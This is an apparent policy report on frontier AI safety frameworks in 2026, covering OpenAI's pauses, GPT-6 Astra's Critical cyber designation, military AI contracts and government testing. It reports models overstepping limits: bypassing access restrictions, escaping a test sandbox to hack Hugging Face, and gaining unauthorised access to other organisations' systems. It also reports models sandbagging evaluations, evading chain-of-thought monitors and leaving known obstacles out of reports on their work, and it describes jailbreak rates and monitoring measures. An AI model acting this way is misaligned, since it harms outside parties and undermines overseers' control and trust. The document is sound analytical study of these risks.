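Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one evaluation, OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, although the task's general instructions called for posting them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent about an hour getting past the restriction on outside access, then posted them on GitHub. OpenAI quickly removed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own entries to the same public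 contest. In another case, the model knowingly evaded a security check in an attempt to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given.

OpenAI paused internal access. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that examines a whole series of actions rather than each one alone. The monitor can pause the work and alert the employee, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the tasks that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access, and after several weeks it had seen no serious attempt to bypass the safeguards.

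This is the best evidence for the developers' reply. The existing tests had missed the behaviour, limited use revealed it, and the company withdrew the model before it reached customers, giving up some useful work. One OpenAI employee, who posts as Roon, welcomed the decision to withdraw a well-loved system even though it slowed the company's own progress.

The incident is also evidence for a threshold. The model had passed the checks that OpenAI then required for limited internal use, but those checks missed a tendency that affected people outside the company. No rule obliged OpenAI to pause the model, and the company chose the conditions for restoring it. The monitor also has a design weakness, because an employee who wants the job finished can dismiss a warning. The replay covered only a small number of known failures. It showed that the safeguards could catch familiar problems, but OpenAI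 had written the new tests because the old ones missed a problem it had not seen before.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July, the day after it described the pause, OpenAI disclosed a more serious case. During a test of hacking ability, its models had left their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, including the answers to the test. The models, which no customer was using, were versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual refusals and a more capable unreleased model.

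Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the incident to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not aboard. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test, and keeping the model from the public did not protect the company.

The models in the incident were being tested and weren't doing practical work for staff, though commentators often discuss it as a failure of internal deployment. In OpenAI's later terms, this was the research stage. Safeguards required only before internal deployment or release would therefore have come too late. A limit on how a developer may test a model with strong hacking skills and no refusals would have applied. OpenAI's framework imposes such a limit during development only at its Critical capability level.

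Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four similar failures in its own tests, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in cybersecurity evaluations that the same partner had built. The models ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions, which is standard for such tests. Anthropic had incorrectly told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

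The time it took to find these cases weakens the claim that developers closely monitor unreleased models. In one incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered an organisation's systems. Anthropic missed the incident when it searched about 141,000 records in July and found it only in August, while preparing records for METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as severe. Complete logs made this thorough search possible, but Anthropic could not have told the affected organisation about the incident until about seven months after it happened.

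Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the newest models lacked proper monitoring during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report based on messages the newspaper had seen. The employees said that OpenAI added no safeguards in response. An OpenAI spokesman said that the company took all security concerns seriously. If the employees' account is accurate, the release date influenced how carefully OpenAI tested the models. The people who decide whether a model passes an internal threshold would face the same pressure if they were also responsible for its launch.

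California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The New York Times had counted about a dozen cases in which OpenAI's systems acted without permission, for example by hacking or trying to breach other organisations, or by hiding mistakes. The state has not yet proved its figure, and the two counts probably use different criteria.

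### What OpenAI changed

After the attack, OpenAI rebuilt its research systems with several barriers instead of one and began using teams of its strongest models to try to break out of them. On 20 September, a model in training still gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. According to IT之家, its central monitoring system, Control Room, can now stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of being ordered to.

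OpenAI has also asked outsiders to examine the stages before release. According to a passage quoted on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, Apollo's team at OpenAI will assess four claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. The result may depend on what counts as subversion. The long-horizon model deliberately evaded a security check, but apparently to finish its task rather than to work against OpenAI.

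Employees who use the models every day would be useful sources for outside assessors. But Apollo may speak freely only with those OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve the company before a substantive conversation with anyone else, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack, where staff might mention a model's odd behaviour long before anyone writes an incident report. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

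## The first OpenAI model at the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had to apply the strictest clause in its Preparedness Framework for the first time while it was rebuilding its research systems after the Hugging Face attack, in which Astra had played no part. It began releasing the model 27 days after the announcement and published several posts in between, so outsiders can compare much of its conduct with the framework.

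### What the framework required

When a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold.

The clause requires OpenAI to specify the safeguards but not to publish them. "Further development" could mean only more training of the same model, or it could include the model's successors. The duty to halt applies only to a model that has reached the threshold, not to one that OpenAI forecasts will reach it.

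Release is a separate decision, for which OpenAI must conclude that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

### From the first warning to the release

On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI first concluded, based on its tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and encrypted weights, and let the rest continue under monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the company had voluntarily told the White House about the delay. This may have been the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because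 of cyber risks.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI later explained that, after the Hugging Face incident, it had paused this training, including some of Astra's, to harden its training systems. This pause was separate from the halt in the framework. Work on Astra never stopped completely. Some training and evaluation already met the new requirements, while a "significant number" of other tasks were still on hold, as was the largest reinforcement learning run OpenAI had planned.

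OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. Four days later it announced that Astra had reached Critical and that the safeguards were good enough for release. Full access to the model's hacking abilities would go first to a small group of testers. According to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026), they included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

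The rollout began on 3 September with some cybersecurity customers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported that other paying users would follow, but not free users or those on the cheapest paid plan.

| Date | Training and testing | Use by staff | Vetted customers and governments | General availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Open for work that met the new controls | Open for work that met the new controls | Closed, with tests by government agencies planned | Closed |
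| 18 August | Partly open, with the largest run on hold | Open for work that met the new controls | Closed | Closed |
| 28 August | Largest run restarted, some smaller runs on hold | No change announced | Closed | Closed |
| 1 September | As on 28 August | No change announced | Access announced for a small group | Closed |
| 3 September | No change announced | No change announced | Open to some cybersecurity customers | Due within days for most paying users |

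OpenAI has not published Astra's weights. The dates of staff use are the hardest to establish. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an alignment test that the model had to pass before internal use, then a period of restricted use before employees could use it more widely as a coding agent. It gives no dates for either. Outside testers also had access before the launch, but OpenAI has not published the dates.

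### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI's most quoted result for Astra was a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark that OpenAI ran itself. The benchmark contains 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description and the fix, and has to build an attack. It makes five attempts and earns full marks if any of them runs code of the attacker's choosing. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

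OpenAI warned that this score may be inflated, because Astra could have learned about old flaws during training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used that. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test with 20 flaws made public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

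Astra scored 42.4% on a harder benchmark, ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Both benchmarks start from known flaws, but one way for a model to reach the Critical threshold is to exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems.

OpenAI's experts tested this more directly by giving Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Working with up to 64 copies of itself as assistants, Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this build of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

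Outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems, and Irregular's result gave OpenAI grounds to argue that Astra fell just short of the Critical threshold. To its credit, OpenAI applied the Critical label anyway, despite the delay and cost it brought.

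### The evidence that the safeguards were enough

Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison probably overstates Astra's improvement because, according to the system card, OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests use prompts designed to defeat earlier models, which lowers those models' scores. But half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to create Astra's training data, so the improvement is unlikely to be simple memorisation.

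At a refusal rate of 91.5%, 8.5% of these attempts succeeded. If an attacker made five independent attempts at that rate, the chance of at least one success would be about 36% (1 − 0.915^5), compared with 93% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses classifiers and account bans in the public product, which would lower the figure. Still, refusals alone would not stop a patient attacker.

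OpenAI also had to show that Astra would not attack anything on its own initiative. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second, forbidden target in the surrounding system. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. In a test of everyday office tasks, Astra worked around a warning or an access barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for its predecessor. Astra's rate is still high for a model that needed extra safeguards because of its skill at getting past barriers. OpenAI noted that most of these cases were low-stakes and that its other controls would probably have stopped many of them.

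Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra followed instructions about what to write in its chain of thought in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. A model with that much control could leave its real reasons out of its chain of thought. The institute had limited time and could not finish testing Astra as an agent, and it made no claim about whether the model evades monitors in practice.

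In OpenAI's tests, researchers told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught less than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all cases for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that underperformed in secret. This hardly matters for cybersecurity, because Astra's scores had already put it in Critical, the top category. It matters more for biology, where Astra stayed below Critical, and for AI self-improvement, where it stayed below High, because both findings depend partly on Astra having performed as well as it could.

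### Comparing the rule with what OpenAI did

OpenAI did not update its framework in time, so it designated Astra under the April 2025 text. It had published no Critical standard by then, and by late November 2026 it had apparently published neither a standard nor a revised framework. The closest substitute is the safeguards chapter of Astra's system card, a public summary of a confidential report, but it describes what OpenAI did for one model, not what any Critical model must have. OpenAI had written only that it "expected" to update the framework, so failing to do so was not quite a broken promise.

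Whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction to halt depends on when Astra reached the Critical threshold. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, read the framework as a commitment to pause development at Critical to give the company time to work out further protections. If Astra had reached Critical by 6 August, when the tests alarmed OpenAI, the company should have stopped all development until it had a standard, but it continued some of it.

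OpenAI could reply that the duty to halt began only with its formal finding on 1 September, and that it never had to halt anything because by then it considered the safeguards sufficient. This fits the wording but makes the clause almost useless, since a developer could continue for as long as it had not reached a formal finding. A better defence is that the controls OpenAI listed on 7 August were the specified safeguards, and that it stopped whatever did not meet them. In that case, OpenAI wrote the standard and began applying it on the same day. It did not explain in its August and September posts which reading it had followed.

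The restart on 28 August is the hardest step to reconcile with the text. The large run was for future versions of Astra, which OpenAI presumably expected to be at least as capable, and the formal finding was still four days away. OpenAI had set new requirements for the run, some of them fairly concrete, especially those on monitoring. It aimed to alert its teams within 30 minutes of spotting worrying activity, and expected them to pause the work if they could not show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. It estimated that this monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI wrote that it had also raised its alignment thresholds, but it did not publish them.

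The release decision followed the framework's procedure more closely. OpenAI considered misuse and unauthorised action separately and worked through scenarios such as a self-spreading attack on widely used software. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership made the decision. The announcement on 1 September reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the jailbreaks, but it did not include a pass mark, so readers could not tell whether a lower rate would have delayed the release.

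### Did the framework govern the outcome?

There is a good case that the written threshold changed what OpenAI did. It gave staff a reason to stop and leaders something specific to announce. OpenAI halted some work, delayed the release by several weeks, and gave a small group access to the most dangerous abilities first. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that pacing should mean giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than imposing a fixed delay. By that measure, a short pause can be enough if developers meet those standards before it ends.

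The less favourable reading is that OpenAI decided what was sufficient as it went along. In 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticised the phrase "sufficiently minimize" as too vague, and OpenAI later used that phrase to justify Astra's release. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought the company was making a legitimate effort, but told Axios that how long and how strong such efforts were would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. He also argued that more researchers would have left without a pause, and keeping researchers is a motive that has little to do with any threshold.

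The Hugging Face attack makes it difficult to isolate the framework's effect, because OpenAI would probably have tightened its research systems that summer even if Astra had been mediocre at hacking. The threshold seems to have added the public designation, the stricter controls on Astra in particular, and some of the delay. Someone who had read the framework in April 2025 could have predicted that OpenAI would slow down and add safeguards at this point, but not the details that a standard would have settled: which work would stop, for how long, and what evidence would allow it to start again.

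### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's next decision was stricter than the framework clearly required. In late September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised task or telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Neither fault is a dangerous capability, but the framework could have led to the same result because it requires safeguards against misalignment for a Critical model. OpenAI's explanation, however, was that the model had not met the company's own expectations.

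GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, together with a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI classed both as Critical in cybersecurity. According to system card passages quoted by thezvi, both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This seems similar to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may well have been much better than the abandoned model, but OpenAI has not published a measure that GPT-6.1 Astra failed and GPT-6.2 Astra passed.

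OpenAI also found that the new models were easier to jailbreak than before, so it made them refuse more high-risk requests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. thezvi suspected that the model had deliberately underperformed on some of the biology evaluations. This is speculation, but OpenAI would have trouble disproving it after the results for GPT-6 Astra.

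In September, OpenAI planned to extend Astra's advanced cyber functions to Daybreak Blue, but for GPT-6.2 Astra it limited reduced refusals to Daybreak Red. Meanwhile, models at the Critical threshold became ordinary products. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Sol for everyday work and says many OpenAI employees use it by default. Eleven weeks earlier, OpenAI had not released any model at that threshold.

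## Governments as users

A government can use a model through more than one access channel at once. In September 2026, OpenAI gave a small first group of outsiders, including the US government, access to GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities. Nine days after announcing that group, it offered the same model, with its ordinary safeguards, to almost everyone who works for an American public body.

Government deployment means that a public body uses a model for its own work. The main uses are office work, cyber defence, and military or intelligence work on classified networks, which hold secret information and are closed to outsiders.

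| Use | Model version | Remaining safeguards | Who can monitor it | Does the framework apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | Mostly the commercial model | The public's refusals and classifiers | The developer, if it keeps records | Yes, as for any customer |
| Cyber defence | Commercial or specialised models with fewer refusals | Vetting, the remaining refusals, limits on use | The developer, if it keeps records | Yes, as for vetted customers |
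| Classified work with Anthropic's models | Claude Gov | Training and contract terms | The government | Presumably, as an external deployment |
| Classified work with OpenAI's models | Safety-trained models in the cloud | Training, OpenAI's classifiers and contract terms | OpenAI's security-cleared staff and the government | Presumably, as an external deployment |

### Office work

OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) describes an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for the US government. From October 2026 to the end of 2028, federal agencies pay no licence fee for ChatGPT and half the usual price for what they use. OpenAI extended the offer to state, local and tribal governments, which makes about 23 million people eligible. More than a million government employees already had access.

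Much government use of AI models is harmless. OpenAI says Georgia's revenue department used its tools to cut the time needed to digitise a tax form from as much as two weeks to 15 minutes. Agencies doing such work get the same models as banks and universities, and the Preparedness Framework does not treat these agencies differently. OpenAI promises not to train its models on data from ChatGPT Enterprise. The service an agency chooses determines whether OpenAI also keeps records that it could review for misuse.

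Anthropic signed its own agreement with the GSA in August 2025 to supply Claude Gov to the executive, Congress and the courts. Claude Gov, which Anthropic had built for national security users, has fewer safeguards than the commercial Claude. Google and xAI also signed GSA agreements that summer and autumn, for less than a dollar per agency.

The commercial version of a model can be too restrictive for a public body. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The episode later became evidence against Anthropic in court. The order doesn't describe the prompts, but a disease agency's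 routine questions could easily resemble those of someone planning an attack.

### Cyber defence

In April 2026, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 US federal cyber defenders in Washington. It also began briefing the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) so that it could vet them and sign them up. At the time, government applicants went through the same vetting as companies, according to a source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*.

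By September, OpenAI had changed its policy for American governments. It promised to approve every verified government body for Daybreak Blue, the defensive tier of its trusted-access programme, and to charge them half the commercial price. Governments apply through a separate form. They can also request Daybreak Red, but OpenAI did not promise to approve those requests.

A town's security team gets automatic approval for Blue, but Blue alone reduces refusals only on OpenAI's older models. Even with Red approval, OpenAI's remaining safeguards could block some of the team's requests.

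Small towns and local water companies have old systems and few specialists, which is a good reason to make approval easy. But confirming that an applicant is a town council doesn't show that the council protects its passwords. If 1,000 local governments each enrolled five people, and each person had the earlier calculation's invented 0.1% yearly chance of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 1 − 0.999^5,000, or about 99%. The older models in the Blue tier limit what an intruder would gain.

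Anthropic has been more selective than OpenAI. Axios reported that at least two of the organisations that first received Mythos Preview were in the federal government, and that the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage, was testing the model. Anthropic is also cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, whereas OpenAI's policy treats being a government as a reason for approval.

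### Classified networks

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used Claude Gov since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The California court order describes in unusual detail how this works, because Anthropic had to explain it to defend itself.

Claude Gov keeps some of the safety training the commercial Claude receives. Its monitoring system gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the system can't stop anything. Anthropic also can't read the Pentagon's prompts, change the model after delivery or shut it down. The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host the model run their own tests before each new model goes into use, without Anthropic's supervision.

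The usage policy that customers must accept is also looser. By January 2026, it allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence, for some intelligence collection and for offensive cyber operations. The two remaining prohibitions were on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either one and relied on the contract.

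As written, OpenAI's arrangement gives the developer more control. OpenAI argued in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that its limits were easier to enforce than Anthropic's because its models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a drone's computer, and its own security-cleared staff stay involved. OpenAI also runs and updates the classifiers and does not supply models without safety training. The NSA and other intelligence agencies would need a separate contract, according to CDO Magazine.

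Outsiders can't check how well any of this works. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement was "safety theater". He was not neutral, since the Pentagon had cut ties with Anthropic hours earlier. Still, OpenAI has not explained what would happen if one of its classifiers flagged an operation that the Pentagon considered lawful and urgent.

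Much less is known about Google's and xAI's terms, partly because neither company has had to explain them in court. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. That December, it opened its GenAI.mil platform to staff with Google's Gemini as the first model, and later that month it announced that xAI's Grok would be added. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, which should include Google's and xAI's. The clause establishes what the Pentagon may do with Gemini or Grok, but not which requests the models will still refuse or who reads the logs.

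### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

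Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons on its own, given the harm a mistake could cause. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon's argument was about who decides how it uses AI models. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, claimed that Anthropic wanted officials to call the company for permission whenever they needed an exception. That would be a serious problem in the middle of a battle. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions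 beyond the usage policy.

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would let the Pentagon exclude it from contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second implies that national security depends on its product.

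Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court.

The narrower law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended this designation and the wider bans in March, and ruled against the government on most points in August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had largely abandoned its original claim that Anthropic could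 tamper with Claude after delivery. Lin also noted that Michael emailed Amodei a revised contract the day after the designation, writing "I think we are very close here".

The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers manipulation by "any person". On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under this law two to one. The majority held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The judges accepted as evidence the CDC's refused prompts and a claim that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the Pentagon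 feared deaths if a model refused to cooperate during active operations. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

The two rulings are compatible on the wording of the laws, since the second law is broader, but they conflict on motive. Lin found that Anthropic's public statements caused the designation, whereas the D.C. Circuit majority found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term caused it. They also treated some of the evidence differently. Lin's order records that an Anthropic executive questioned one military use of Claude, but that Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

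On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not decided, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree to a rehearing. Until the court decides, one designation is void, so civilian agencies may use Claude again. The other is still in force, so the Pentagon can order its contractors to remove Claude from their work on its contracts.

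The Pentagon's avoidance of Anthropic has been less consistent than the designation suggests. It used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it can find and repair software flaws. As of 20 November, he still called Anthropic a supply chain risk and said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

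### Usage policies and capability thresholds

A usage policy sets out what a customer may do with a model, while a capability threshold determines which safeguards the developer must put in place, whoever the customer is. Both can lead a model to refuse a request, but the Pentagon dispute concerned only the usage policy. Neither surveillance nor autonomous weapons is among the four risks that Anthropic assessed under its safety framework for Mythos Preview, so Anthropic could have accepted "all lawful uses" without changing that framework.

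A model well below every capability threshold can still be dangerous when used for mass surveillance. For example, a government agency could use an older model to cheaply sort millions of citizens' messages by political opinion. Anthropic's usage policy would forbid this, but a safety framework would require no safeguards, because the danger comes from the number of messages and the agency's power over the people who wrote them.

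Conversely, a framework can require safeguards even for a use that the developer permits. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations. Suppose OpenAI gave similar permission for a model that had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold, and a military unit used the model to disable an enemy's radar. The framework would still require safeguards against severe harm. For example, the model might spread the attack to a hospital network, or a spy might steal an operator's account. OpenAI could not rely on refusals to prevent such harm, because the model would have to help with attacks. It would need other safeguards, such as limits on which networks the model could reach and a person to approve each step.

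A government contract can therefore waive part of a usage policy without waiving the framework, but a single change to the model can affect both. If a developer removes refusals so that a military customer can do permitted work, it also removes a safeguard its framework assessment relied on, and it should redo that assessment.

### When the user is a state

Some capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's High in biology and Anthropic's CB-1, concern help for people with little expertise. A state with its own weapons laboratories already employs experts, so it gains little from a model that can only teach beginners. The higher thresholds are more relevant to states because they cover new kinds of weapon and help for experts. But neither OpenAI's framework nor Google's has a threshold for what a model would add to an army or an intelligence service.

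The frameworks' idea of trust fits governments even less well. Trust-based access depends on users not causing severe harm, but a government at war might deliberately kill thousands of people, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm makes no exception for lawful killing. OpenAI could argue that it meant only illegitimate harm, but someone would then have to judge which wars are legitimate, as a developer in effect already does when it treats an allied government as trustworthy.

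Classified hosting can also prevent the developer from monitoring how its model is used. On the commercial Claude, Anthropic might notice an unusual series of requests about a city's water controls and close the account. On Claude Gov, the monitoring system would record a high score that only the government could read. Such scores could still expose a rogue officer, but they would do little to stop a harmful programme ordered by the government's leaders, because the people reading them would work for those leaders. The developer also could not test whether to trust the customer by widening access gradually and watching for abuse.

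OpenAI's cloud arrangement partly addresses the problem of monitoring government use, but it conflicts with the Pentagon's argument in court. The Pentagon objected to a supplier that could interfere with its operations, and OpenAI claims to have more of the control that the Pentagon feared Anthropic had. Anthropic was helped most by the fact that it could not see, change or stop Claude Gov, but this also makes it a poor monitor of how the model is used. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, even trained refusals could count as a supply chain risk, so a developer might endanger its contracts by keeping safeguards that its own framework requires.

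### The case for trusting governments

The most common reply is that public law constrains governments. OpenAI's contract refers to the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and to the National Security Act of 1947, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*. Citizens can sue a constitutional government, voters can replace it, and legislators can investigate it. None of this is true of a terrorist group, so it makes sense to treat the two differently. However, these controls depend on somebody finding out what the government did, which classification makes much harder. The law may also permit the use that worries the developer, as Anthropic argued about surveillance.

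The military's own oversight addresses some of the same worries. Armed forces have a chain of command, lawyers and rules on the use of force. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous testing before any use of AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*. The Pentagon also knows far more about its own operations than an AI company does, and Anthropic accepted that military decisions belong to the government, not private companies. But this oversight is better at catching mistakes and disobedience than bad orders, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives.

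The argument that governments need AI models for defence is strongest in cybersecurity. Public bodies run hospitals, water systems and tax records on old software, and withholding a model from them won't stop their attackers from using another one. The argument also applies to some military work, since an army facing AI-assisted opponents will reasonably want comparable tools. It is much weaker for domestic surveillance, which affects the people the government is supposed to defend.

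These replies work fairly well for a democracy with independent courts but much less well for a government that jails its critics. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Google's explains how to tell which governments qualify. OpenAI started with the United States and its closest intelligence partners, a choice that reflects American alliances more than how well each government controls its own agencies.

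Developers could address part of the monitoring problem without reading classified prompts. Claude Gov already records risk scores. A contract could require an inspector general, or another official outside the unit using the model, to review high scores and report the number of serious cases to security-cleared staff at the developer. This would give the developer some evidence for its claim that the customer can be trusted, though it would not stop a government determined to misuse the model.

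## Governments as testers and gatekeepers

One part of a government may test a model before another part uses it. The best-known testers are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, and the UK's AI Security Institute. Both rely on developers' cooperation and cannot forbid a release. In June 2026, however, the Department of Commerce used export law against two Claude models, and everyone lost access to them for more than two weeks.

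### How the testers get a model

CAISI made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI can test models before and after release, in classified environments if necessary, and that evaluators from other agencies may take part. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

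Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, but testing a model's refusals requires a version with every safeguard switched on. In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, the US government, the British institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

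| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Before and after release, by agreement | Before release, if the developer offers it |
| Safeguards | Often reduced or removed | Off in some tests, on in others |
| Time | No minimum announced | Varies; too short to finish testing GPT-6 Astra as an agent |
| Publication | Stopped in 2026 | Publishes some results |
| Power to stop a release | None of its own | None |

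According to NIST's announcement, the agreements support "voluntary product improvements". A developer could therefore release a model the day after a bad test result without breaking any term in the announcement.

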